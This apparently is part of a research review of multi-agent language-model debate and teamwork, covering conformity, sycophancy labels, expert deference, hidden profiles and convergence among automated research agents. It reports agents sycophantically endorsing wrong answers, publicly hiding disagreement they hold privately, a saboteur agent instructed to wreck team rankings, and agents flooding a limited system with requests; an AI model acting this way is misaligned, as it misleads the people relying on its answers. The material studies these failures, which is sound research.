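Bertalanič and Fortuna report that agents adopted their peers' most common answer in up to 85.5% of cases, with the highest rate for Qwen on MMLU questions. But the measure seems to count every agent whose answer matched the most common one, including those that had held it all along. If so, the figure overstates how many agents switched. The control with unrelated problems supports this reading, because "adoption" there was about 25% on four-option questions, which is how often an agent would match a random letter.

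The agreement levels give a better idea of the peers' influence. Before any messages, 87.2% of the Qwen agents gave their group's most common answer to the MMLU questions. This share rose to 90.1% after a debate and fell to 81.7% when the agents revised alone. On GSM-Hard, it rose from 58.4% to 83.5% with debate and to 73.0% when the agents revised alone, so more than half of the increase happened without peers. Agents that correct their own mistakes end up agreeing because the right answer is the same for everyone. They had many mistakes to correct, because the prompt allowed only about four lines of working and only 25.6% of first attempts were right.

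Agents can also abandon right answers when they revise alone, so the losses in debate can't all be attributed to peers. Qwen agents on GSM-Hard abandoned 6.9% of their right answers when debating and 6.2% in the control, where they revised alone.

At the opposite extreme, Ministral abandoned 70.0% of its right answers when debating on GSM-Hard, but its agents agreed less than when they worked alone (42.3% against 55.2%). Conformity can't explain this combination of lost answers and lower agreement. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that the extra text disrupted the model's reasoning.

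They also varied how many peers each Qwen agent could see. On the MMLU questions, agreement rose from 81.6% with two peers to 85.4% with four and 90.1% with nine. The accuracy of the vote barely changed, at 60.7%, 59.7% and 60.7%. Someone who treated agreement as a sign of reliability would have trusted the nine-peer groups more, although they were no more accurate.

Smaller follow-up tests covered other models. Groups of Qwen2.5-32B agents reached 96.5% agreement on GSM-Hard, but they scored 58.6% after debating and 63.0% after revising alone. A version of Qwen3-8B that reasons at length before answering scored 90% on the MMLU questions after debating, compared with 87% after revising alone and 86% from a vote on its first answers. In the first exchange of messages, 3.3% of its agents switched from a wrong answer to a right one and 0.6% did the reverse. On GSM-Hard, it scored slightly lower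 after debating than after revising alone (72.0% against 73.6%). These differences are slight, and each benchmark had only 100 questions, but they are a reason not to assume that results from older 7-billion-parameter models hold for current reasoning models.

Debate helped most in a mixed group of five Llamas and five Ministrals, which scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard after debating, compared with 50.0% after revising alone. On the MMLU questions, the same group scored lower after debating (48.0%) than after revising alone (54.5%). Each result comes from a single run.

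### How a group can agree without learning anything

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared the two methods on seven tasks, with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

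Voting's lead with Qwen comes almost entirely from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. Without arithmetic, the two methods are level (73.2% and 73.4%) with Qwen, but voting is still about 2.5 points ahead with Llama. So two rounds of debate weren't always less accurate than a vote, but they took more compute for little or no gain in accuracy.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model of debate. Each agent assigns a weight to every possible answer and chooses each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for each response it saw that gave that answer. They prove that an agent's *expected* belief in the right answer then stays the same from one round to the next, a property that makes the process a martingale.

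An urn shows how this works. Suppose it contains two balls marked A and one marked B. We draw a ball at random and put it back together with a new ball carrying the same letter. With probability 2/3 we draw A, and A's share becomes 3/4. With probability 1/3 we draw B, and A's share becomes 2/4. The expected share of A is

2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3

which is exactly where it started. The same holds for any mixture. If a of the n balls are marked A, the expected share after the next draw is

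(a/n) × (a + 1)/(n + 1) + ((n − a)/n) × a/(n + 1) = a/n

Individual runs still move far from two thirds. The first few draws matter most because each new ball changes the mixture less than the one before. Every run eventually settles near its own share of As. Of the runs that start with two As and one B, a quarter end with a majority of Bs and about a fifth end with more than 90% As.

Agents in a debate can become unanimous because they replace their answers, whereas the urn always keeps its original balls. Suppose three agents have answered A, A and B, and in each round every agent copies one of the previous three answers at random. In the first round, all three choose A with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%, and all three choose B with probability (1/3)³, or about 4%. Once they agree, they have no other answer to copy, so every run eventually ends in agreement. Two thirds of runs end on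 A and one third on B, because the expected share of A stays the same from round to round.

A vote at the start would have chosen A every time. To compare the accuracy of voting and copying, suppose there are only two possible answers and each agent is independently right two thirds of the time. A majority vote of three agents is then right in 20 cases out of 27, or 74%. A group that copies at random until it agrees is right 67% of the time, no better than one agent, but its unanimity makes it look more certain than before.

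Real agents tend to follow the majority, which is less harmful. If an agent that disagrees with the other two always switches to their answer, the group ends with the answer it would have chosen by voting. The average agent's accuracy rises from 67% to 74%, while the group's answer stays the same. This may partly explain Qwen's results on GSM-Hard, where debate raised the accuracy of the average agent but not of the vote.

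### When an argument makes the difference

Both the urn and the proof by Choi and colleagues assume that an answer spreads according to how many agents give it, whether or not it is right. This assumption fails when agents can check the argument for an answer. For example, if two agents solve an equation incorrectly, a third can give the correct solution and invite them to substitute it back into the equation. An agent that does this has a reason to adopt the right answer even if only one other agent gave it.

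Suppose the lone B in the urn is the correct answer and each B ball is twice as likely to be drawn as each A ball. The first draw is then B half the time, so B's expected share after that draw rises from 33.3% to 1/2 × 2/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 37.5%. Further draws keep raising it. Choi and colleagues used the same idea to improve real debates, changing the procedure to give correct responses more influence than misleading ones.

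Wrong answers may also spread more easily than right ones, if they come with more convincing arguments. When both spread equally well, debate can still make a vote less accurate, as the three-agent example shows, but it wouldn't make the average agent less accurate. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right, which therefore suggests that some of its debates favoured wrong answers.

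Some results fit the expectation that debate helps most where answers are easiest to check. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, debate did best on the math benchmark GSM8K and worst on CommonsenseQA. One CommonsenseQA question asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "wearing out" and "falling apart". An agent can defend either, and no calculation can settle which is right.

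Choi and colleagues found the opposite pattern with Qwen. Two rounds of debate did much worse than voting on arithmetic and slightly better on CommonsenseQA (85.7% against 83.0%). Being able to check an argument helps only if agents do check it, and earlier experiments found that models often accept a peer's conclusion they could have rejected.

### Telling agents which peers are sycophantic

If agents can't reliably judge an argument, they might still learn whose answers to discount. *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. A user claims that an answer to an MMLU question is correct, but the answer is always wrong. Each model first judges the claim "correct" or "incorrect" alone. In each of four further rounds, it sees its peers' names and one-word verdicts, but not its own previous verdict,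 and judges the claim again. The majority verdict in the last round is the group's decision.

Before the discussion, Kasprova and colleagues used 250 separate questions to measure how readily each model endorsed a user's wrong answer. The simplest score that worked came from testing each model alone. They ranked the models by score and gave each model one of four labels based on its rank, from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic". During the discussion, each agent saw its peers' labels beside their verdicts, and an explanation of the labels.

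The labels raised the majority's accuracy by 10.5 percentage points. The smallest Llama gained the most, 22 points. On 15 new subjects, the same labels raised the majority's accuracy by 14 points. Accuracy tended to fall over the rounds without labels, but with them it rose and then levelled off.

The labels also changed which agents influenced which. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama changed its verdict, the share of changes that matched the smallest Llama's earlier verdict fell from 24% to 15%. When the smallest Llama changed its verdict, the share that matched the 8-billion-parameter Llama's earlier verdict fell from 21% to 10%. But the smallest Llama kept all of its influence over three of the four Qwen models, so the agents applied the warnings unevenly.

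This is an impressive result for a few words in a prompt, but the user in the test is always wrong, which favours it. An agent that answered "incorrect" every time would score 100%, so anything that makes agents more doubtful could raise accuracy, and the explanation of the labels mentions peers who had endorsed "the user's incorrect stance". Kasprova and colleagues also tried random labels and report that the real ones worked better, so the information in the labels probably accounts for part of the gain. Repeating the test with users who are sometimes right would show whether the labels also make agents reject good answers. This matters because the instructions that helped models resist scripted peers usually made them worse at accepting corrections.

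The labels also measure sycophancy towards a user, not towards other agents. Kasprova and colleagues point out that they can compute the scores without knowing the right answers, which makes the method easy to apply. But if a user were right, a model that sensibly accepted the correction would be scored as just as sycophantic as one that gave in.

ConsensAgent, a method that Priya Pitre, Naren Ramakrishnan and Xuan Wang published in 2025, instead refines the agents' prompts to discourage copying. Yao and colleagues object that ConsensAgent treats sycophancy as purely harmful, even though an agent that never yields can't adopt a correct answer from a peer.

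### Why some groups never agree

Not all groups of agents converge. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) reports that 17 of 18 juries of language model agents failed to agree. This should have been rare if agents give way to each other as readily as some debate results suggest.

Part of the difference may come from how agreement is defined. A vote produces an answer even when agents are divided, but a single holdout can prevent a unanimous verdict, so agents can conform a good deal and still almost never reach unanimity. Suppose twelve jurors each have a 90% chance of ending on the majority's side, independently of one another. All twelve would do so only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). If each had a 79% chance, about 17 juries in 18 would fail to agree.

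A verdict also depends on how much doubt is reasonable, which jurors can't calculate. Agents deciding a verdict would therefore lack one reason for converging that exists on mathematics problems, where agents working separately converge just by getting the answer right.

The debate experiments differ in similar ways, and each has features that push in both directions:

| Experiment | Favours agreement | Favours a lasting split |
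|---|---|---|
| *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* | The prompt offers the others' reasoning as advice and asks for an updated answer | Each agent still sees its own earlier response |
| Yao and colleagues | With three agents, one side usually has a majority | With two agents, neither side does |
| Bertalanič and Fortuna | Each agent sees up to nine copies of itself | The prompt warns that peers may be wrong and lets agents keep their answers |
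| Kasprova and colleagues | There are only two possible verdicts, and agents don't see their own last one | The labels give agents a reason to discount some peers |

The hidden verdict in the last row may matter most, because a small Qwen model in an earlier experiment switched answers much more often when its own answer was no longer in the transcript.

A 2025 study in *EPJ Data Science* attributes agents' convergence to persuasion. If that is right, agents should respond to what their peers write and not only to how many peers there are. Two results offer some support for this. Better arguments influenced Llama-3.1-8B more in the tests with scripted peers, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong when debating the MMLU questions.

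Persuasion explains other results less well. On GSM-Hard, groups of Qwen2.5-7B agents scored 63.2% when they read reasoning about unrelated problems and 58.8% when they read their peers' reasoning about the problem they were solving. Bertalanič and Fortuna caution that the unrelated reasoning may have shown the agents useful arithmetic steps. Even so, if the agents were responding mainly to good arguments, the relevant reasoning should have helped more. Persuasion also wouldn't by itself make agreement more accurate, because an agent can argue persuasively for a wrong answer.

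## Why teams with a known expert do worse than the expert

In most debates, agents don't know which of them is right. If this were the main reason correct answers get lost, teams should do much better once they are told who the expert is. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this with teams of four agents in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*. Naming the expert hardly helped on two of their three ranking tasks. It helped much more on benchmarks of exam-style questions, though this isn't obvious from the paper's headline figures.

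### Ranking what to keep after a crash

The ranking tasks come from research on human teams. In NASA Moon Survival, a crew that has crash-landed on the Moon must rank 15 items by their importance for survival. Lost at Sea is a similar task about a yacht fire. A team's error is the number of places each item is from its official rank, added up over all items, so putting the most important item third adds two to the error. In Student Body President, the team ranks four election candidates.

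All four agents first answer alone. They then share their answers, discuss them for four rounds without assigned roles, and each give a final answer. A majority vote decides the team's answer. One agent, the expert, also has the official reasoning about every item (or all the facts about the candidates). In one condition, Pappu and colleagues don't tell the team about the expert. In another, they tell the team which agent has the most accurate ranking, and to start from that ranking, change it only for a clear reason, and avoid averaging.

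Each team had four agents: four copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, four of GPT-4o-mini, or two of each. Both are cheap models from 2024. The table shows the teams' average errors, where lower is better.

| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert unnamed | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
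| Student Body President | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

On the Moon task, the expert misplaced each item by about one place on average, and the team by about 1.7.

A team can do worse than its expert because it doesn't identify the expert or because it doesn't make use of the expert it has identified. Pappu and colleagues separate these failures by telling the team who the expert is. The resulting improvement measures the failure to identify the expert, and the remaining gap between the team's error and the expert's when working alone measures the failure to use the expert. On the Moon task, naming the expert brought no improvement and left a gap of 10.6 places. In Lost at Sea, it reduced the gap by 1.2 places, also leaving 10.6. Pappu and colleagues therefore attribute the shortfall to the failure to use the expert. Student Body President fits this explanation less well, because naming the expert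 reduced the gap by 1.6 places and left only 2.0.

Discussion itself could also hurt the team's performance, for example by confusing the agents with a lot of text. This is unlikely, because the teams of four experts did about as well as one expert, although there were only nine runs per task.

### The gap on benchmarks

Pappu and colleagues say that a team has strong synergy if it at least matches its best member. The relative synergy gap is the team's shortfall divided by the best member's result. On the ranking tasks, teams with a named expert made errors 59% to 82% larger than the expert's.

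Every benchmark team combined different models, and all but one team used newer models. For example, GPT-5 worked with Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. The exception was the team for MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, which consisted of GPT-4o-mini and three other old models. Each team answered 100 questions per benchmark.

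In this experiment, no agent received extra information. The expert on each question was a model that had answered it correctly alone, or the most accurate model overall if none had. Pappu and colleagues compare the team's actual score with the score it would get if it adopted the right answer whenever at least one member had it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the team scored 28.0% without a named expert, compared with a possible 47.5%, so the relative gap is (47.5 − 28.0) ÷ 47.5, or 41.1%.

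| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Best single model | Team, expert unnamed | Team, expert named | At least one member right | Relative gap, expert unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0% | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 6.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% | 14.4% |
| SimpleQA | 44.0% | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% | 18.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0% | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
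| MATH-500 | 61.0% | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% | 20.3% |

The paper's conclusion attributes the range of 6.3% to 41.1% to teams that know who the expert is, but these figures come from teams that don't. Applying the same formula to the teams with a named expert gives 3.7% to 24.2%. The standard is also very demanding, since no single model comes close to it on most of the benchmarks. Teams with a named expert beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. That comparison slightly favors the teams, because naming an expert for each question reveals which model was right, and a single model gets no such help.

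The benchmark results also don't support attributing most of the shortfall to teams failing to use a known expert well. Telling the team which member was the expert raised its score by 7 points on GPQA Diamond, 9 on SimpleQA and 12 on MATH-500, and each gain was larger than the remaining gap between the team and the expert. The remaining gap was larger than the gain only on MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam.

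One likely reason for the difference between the two kinds of task is that agents can compromise on a ranking but not on a single answer. An agent can easily move an item from ninth place to fifth, but if it prefers answer B and the expert prefers D, it can't meet the expert halfway. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) contrasts the teams' failure to give known experts enough weight with Kasprova and colleagues' finding that reliability labels changed which agents had influence. The agents in Kasprova and colleagues' experiment could only answer "correct" or "incorrect", so they couldn't compromise either.

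Discussion without a named expert beat a vote without discussion on all five benchmarks. Many debate experiments found less benefit from discussion, and the difference is probably due partly to how unequal these teams' members were. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 scored 29% alone and its three teammates scored 12.5% to 15%, so the weaker models often outvoted it when there was no discussion.

### Meeting in the middle

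Pappu and colleagues call proposals that balance a non-expert's own view against the expert's "integrative compromise". Suppose the expert correctly ranks an item first and the three other agents rank it ninth. Averaging the four ranks places the item at (1 + 9 + 9 + 9) ÷ 4 = 7, six places below its correct rank.

In one Moon discussion, the expert argued against ranking a portable heating unit higher, because the crew would be on the light side of the Moon and their spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another agent replied that these were valid points, then proposed moving the unit up to eighth place as a compromise.

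The alternative is to adopt the expert's judgement in place of one's own, as the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski argue a layperson should do with a recognised authority. Pappu and colleagues take this as their standard for good teamwork, but complete deference isn't always the best policy. Suppose the expert typically misplaces an item by one place and the other three by three places, and their mistakes are independent. A plain average then has a typical error of

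√(1² + 3² + 3² + 3²) ÷ 4 ≈ 1.3

which is worse than the expert's. But an average that gives the expert 75% of the weight has a typical error of about 0.87, which is better than the expert's. (The best weights are proportional to 1 ÷ error².) Even a plain average beats the expert if the others' typical errors are less than about 2.2 times as large. So combining views isn't a mistake in itself. The compromising teams go wrong by giving the expert too little weight, and the cost is higher still if the other agents share the same mistakes, as copies of one model often do.

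To test whether compromise is associated with worse results, Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label the behaviour in about 30 conversations per task, all with a named expert. Two people checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 94% of them. The table shows the correlation between how often each behaviour occurred and how much the team's error exceeded the expert's.

| Behaviour | NASA Moon Survival | Lost at Sea | Student Body President |
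|---|---|---|---|
| A non-expert defers to the expert | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| A non-expert proposes a compromise | +0.55 | +0.18 | +0.69 |
| The expert gives ground | +0.58 | +0.16 | +0.61 |
| The expert holds firm | −0.27 | +0.20 | −0.57 |

Teams did worse when their agents compromised more and better when they deferred more to the expert, but the relationship is clear on only two of the tasks. None of the correlations for Lost at Sea is distinguishable from zero.

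The correlations also don't prove that compromise caused the errors. The conversations came from three different combinations of models, and a model that compromises a lot might also be bad at ranking. An expert that explains its reasoning poorly could both prompt other models to propose compromises and lose the final vote.

Changing the instructions gives better evidence. Pappu and colleagues ran an automatic search for a prompt that would make teams use the expert better on the Moon task. The resulting long prompt told agents, among other things, that copying the expert's ranking exactly was the safest strategy. The team's error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone, which closed about two thirds of the gap. Deferring more seems to help, although agents who copy the expert's ranking have little left to discuss.

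### Larger teams and a saboteur

Pappu and colleagues also compared teams of two, four and eight agents, each with one expert. On all three ranking tasks, larger teams fell further behind their expert, whether or not the team knew who the expert was (correlations of 0.32 to 0.59). Averaging the members' rankings would produce this pattern. If the expert ranks an item first and everyone else ranks it ninth, the average is fifth in a team of two, seventh in a team of four and eighth in a team of eight. The experiment added only non-experts, so it doesn't show that a larger team with proportionally more experts would do worse.

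Giving each member's opinion similar weight can also protect a team from sabotage. In another experiment, with no expert on the team, one agent had the worst possible ranking and instructions to make the team do badly. Errors on the two survival tasks barely increased. Pappu and colleagues suggest that compromising reduces a saboteur's influence as well as an expert's.

Averaging can work surprisingly well on a ranking, even with a saboteur on the team. Suppose three agents rank 15 items identically, the saboteur reverses their ranking, and the team sorts the items by average position. The item the three rank first averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 15) ÷ 4 = 4.5, their second averages 5, and so on up to 11.5 for their last. The averages are closer together than the original positions, but the order is the same.

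The honest agents may simply have recognised a bad ranking, though. These models can do the Moon task reasonably well without help, and a list that puts oxygen last is easy to reject. There were also only three runs per condition. Nobody told the team that the saboteur was an expert, and a saboteur with false credentials would be a harder test, since agents in Soffer and colleagues' experiment followed credentialed peers much more often.

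### Is alignment training to blame?

Pappu and colleagues suggest that compromise may come from alignment training, which teaches models to behave as people want, including by being helpful. They present this as a hypothesis and note that they didn't compare the models with their base versions.

Agreeableness is a somewhat appealing explanation, especially for the expert's behaviour. An expert that has the official reasoning but makes concessions when others object is much like an assistant that drops a correct answer because a user is unhappy with it. The other agents' behaviour is harder to explain this way. Pappu and colleagues had told them who the expert was and asked them to avoid averaging, so an agreeable agent would have deferred to the expert. Agreeableness would lead them to compromise only if they were trying to please everyone in the discussion at once.

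Evidence from simpler tasks doesn't favour the hypothesis either. The base models that Kumarappan and Mujoo tested adopted their peers' answers about as often as tuned models did. But the models only had to pick a letter, so the result may not apply to bargaining over a list.

The discussion format might also contribute. An agent that has to speak in each of four rounds needs something to say, and a small change to the ranking is easy to suggest. On the benchmarks, Pappu and colleagues tried letting agents stay silent. With the expert named, this raised the score on MMLU-Pro by two points and lowered it on the other four benchmarks, so having to speak probably isn't the main problem there. They didn't report the same test for the ranking tasks, where small changes are easier to make.

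People have had no alignment training, which makes them a useful comparison. Pappu and colleagues cite older research in which human teams matched their expert once they knew who it was. People do much worse when nobody tells them who the expert is. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human group chats with groups of three agents on the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The agents used three Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and gpt-oss-20b.

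Human groups also often do worse than their best member. In 48% of the human groups, the members' average score after the discussion was below the best member's score before it, compared with 22% to 41% of the agent groups, depending on the models. Groups of three Qwen3-14B agents beat their best member's initial score about half the time.

In reaching this result, agents followed the majority more than people did and settled on an answer earlier. Tak and colleagues assigned some agents to be teachers and others to be students. The students didn't simply follow the teacher, and discussion could lead a teacher to abandon a right answer. So a title doesn't reliably give an agent influence, just as being named the expert didn't on the survival tasks.

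Overall, alignment training remains a possible cause of compromise, but nobody has shown that it is one.

### What only one member knows

Sometimes no member of a team is an expert, but the team would have the answer if its members pooled what they knew. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. In the 1980s, Garold Stasser and William Titus found that groups of people often miss the answer then, because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows. *Consilience* (2026) summarises a 2012 meta-analysis that found the same bias across many later studies.

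Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a benchmark of 65 such problems, called HiddenBench. In one of them, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. They can reach West City by a bridge, East Town by a tunnel, and North Hill by a driveway. All four know that West City has well-stocked hotels and East Town has volunteers, while North Hill has only a school without much privacy. Each leader also knows one fact that the others don't:

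- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A huge fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. North Hill is the only safe choice, but no leader can tell this from a single fact, and nobody knows that the others have different information.

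Across 15 models, agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussing such problems, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. Almost none of the agents starts with the right answer, so unlike in the failures described in earlier sections, they don't abandon one. They mostly agree from the beginning, and the discussion confirms what they already share.

Results varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 67.1% after discussion, up 45 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 55.0%, while GPT-5 Nano gained nothing. Neither larger size nor better individual reasoning reliably predicted success, and the GPT-5 versions did little better than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Li and colleagues noticed that the best models would remark that a teammate's fact was new to them and ask what else others knew, while weaker models agreed on a town before the facts had been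 shared.

People find these problems hard too. On three of them, human groups scored 12.5% before discussion and 38.5% after it, while people with all the facts scored 60.4%. Discussion therefore closed about half of the gap caused by the missing facts. For GPT-4.1, it closed less than a third of the gap, raising the score from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% with all the facts.

Li and colleagues then tested whether agents fail to share their facts or fail to use the facts they receive. On 18 of the problems, GPT-4.1 scored 3.7% after an ordinary discussion. When a program added all of each agent's facts to that agent's first message, the score rose to 92.6%, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. They may have shared too little partly because the standard prompt asked for only one or two sentences per message, which leaves little room for a list of facts.

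A simple procedure recovered most of the loss. In each of two rounds, every agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 scored 80.0% this way, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 17.3% to 72.7%. Because the agents shared both facts and objections, we can't tell which mattered more.

Adding a dissenter is a much less reliable remedy. In tests on three problems, telling one of four agents to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Dissent may do more harm than good when a model's agents already share their facts well.

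With hidden profiles, weighing opinions may also not be enough, however well a team does it. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance that they match, and no way of combining those two reports gives the answer. The agents have to tell each other the types. In a test with more product details, the best method of combining probabilities got 44 of 60 cases right with each of three small models, while passing on the facts themselves got all 60 right.

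### Disagreement that agents keep to themselves

Agents can also hold back an answer they have already reached. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, studied this in nine models, including newer ones such as Gemini 3.8 Flash. In every round of a hidden-profile discussion, they also asked each agent for its answer separately, telling it that nobody would see the reply, and compared this private answer with its public one. They don't claim that the private answer is what the model really believes.

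Their mathematical model shows when a few agents with the right answer can still win over a team that is almost entirely wrong. An agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway with probability c. If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a. If it speaks up instead, the open disagreement makes agents reconsider, and γ measures how strongly this moves them towards the right answer on balance. The right answer spreads if

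(1 − c) × γ > c × a

or, rearranged, if c is below γ ÷ (γ + a). With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the limit is about 0.55, so discussion can rescue the team as long as agents hide fewer than 55% of their disagreements. If agents always adopted what they stated (a = 1), they could hide only 37.5%.

In the experiments, discussion helped less the further a team was above its limit. Agents hid their disagreement less when told to answer honestly, and more when told to value cohesion. Mansuri and colleagues also directly controlled whether agents hid disagreement, using four models. When agents always hid it, discussion brought almost no benefit. When they never hid it, only GPT-4o-mini improved, because the other three models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave much the same answers in public and in private.

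Models that reason before answering hid their disagreement less often, but they were more likely to adopt the majority's answer privately as well. Switching the reasoning off made discussion more useful, whereas in the tests with scripted peers, reasoning usually helped models keep their correct answers. In a hidden profile, most agents start with facts that point to the wrong option, so careful reasoning can commit them more firmly to it. The reasoning models also tended to share the clues that supported their own answer and keep the others private.

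## How research and idea-generating agents settle on the same approach

A team of agents choosing a research method or proposing an experiment has no answer key, as an exam does, so it can settle on the first plan that works without finding out that another would have worked better. The team also has more to gain from converging than it would on an exam, because agents that build on one good plan can often improve it faster than agents that each start from scratch.

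### The same idea without any copying

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several groups of agents built on the same Claude model. In one, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another group, each agent had to create something impressive, and over half wrote either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that could compile itself.

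Agents in separate runs can't read each other's titles, and agents that start at the same moment have little chance to copy a name. The first two examples therefore seem similar to the river metaphors for time, which models agreed on before exchanging any messages. Anthropic similarly explains that agents act alike when they have the same underlying model, context and surrounding software, because only these distinguish one agent from another. It doesn't attribute the similarity to helpfulness training or to agents copying whichever one proposed something first.

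The third example is less clear, because those agents could communicate. But they still duplicated each other's work, and agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

Agents that choose the same plan can also interfere with each other. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity. Sending requests very often is a sensible plan for one agent, but all of them did it, and in one run they sent 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted.

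### Forty-five agents with one prompt

Agents with the same model and prompt don't always do the same thing. Anthropic gave 45 agents an identical prompt, a shared forum and the task of finding flaws in 15 open-source software projects. For comparison, it ran independent agents that were each given a particular part of the software to search.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the forum group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. A forum group of Opus 4.8 agents found 41. About half of the 266 flaws were in places where the independent agents hadn't been told to look. In the places both searched, the two methods found roughly the same number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods. The agents in the forum group also built their own tools and began to specialise.

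These agents probably spread out partly because a separate arbiter accepted only new flaws. An agent gained nothing by repeating another's find, and the forum showed which flaws had already been found. The agents that wrote ray tracers had no such reason to avoid each other's ideas. This is only a guess, because the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the forum from that of letting agents search wherever they liked. A better test would give 45 agents the same freedom without a forum.

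### Nine researchers with different starting points

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to keep agents from pursuing near-identical ideas. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, an open problem in AI safety. Their score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one could reach 80%, a method that reaches 70% scores 0.5.

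Two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Each agent got a different, intentionally vague starting point, such as trying interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, or thinking about giving some training examples more weight. The agents shared findings on a forum and could download each other's code. After five more days, the agents reached 0.97.

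Without the different starting points, the agents "quickly settled on similar ideas" and made much less progress, though their score was still almost triple the human one.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured how varied the ideas were in both teams. They had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, then calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use at each step:

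H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of active agents working in a given family. If nine agents work in nine different families, the entropy is about 3.2 bits. If six work in one family and the other three each work in a different one, it is about 1.4 bits, and if all nine work in the same family, it is 0. The team without starting points soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, where a model learns from its own outputs. The starting points largely prevented this.

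Both teams had a forum, so the comparison doesn't show whether the agents without starting points copied each other or already had the same preferences. A smaller test suggests that shared preferences were at least part of the cause. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, self-training was heavily over-represented in that pool too.

Agents given these specific ideas did much worse than agents given vague directions. The ideas were too similar, and many sounded principled but didn't work, so agents that had committed to them wasted effort they would otherwise have spent on other approaches.

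The evidence that different starting points help is encouraging, but it comes from only one team of nine agents in each condition. The researchers also supplied the starting points, which may have helped by suggesting good methods as well as by keeping the agents' approaches different. Giving all nine agents the full list of starting points would help to distinguish these explanations.

### When different directions don't help

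A follow-up with a newer model found no such benefit. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five Opus 4.8 agents train small models to behave better in ten respects, such as being less sycophantic or deceptive. Before each team started, other agents surveyed the published research, and all five members read the survey.

The agents did well on most measures, but their methods were often very similar. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following an earlier paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Chen, Wen and Kirchner attribute this to the dominant literature. If so, the agents converged partly because they all drew on the same successful published methods, as human researchers might.

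The variety of ideas stayed level or declined slightly over a run while scores kept rising. This is weak evidence that variety is useless, because scores can rise simply as agents learn from earlier attempts. Two other comparisons are better evidence. The 30 runs that began with a human researcher's idea did about as well as the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving each of a team's five agents a different human idea didn't help either.

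The two studies may not conflict. Agents in the earlier study had vague directions, while those in the later study had to implement a specific idea faithfully before moving on. Specific ideas had already worked badly in the earlier study. The later agents' favourite methods may also have been good enough that trying others would have gained little.

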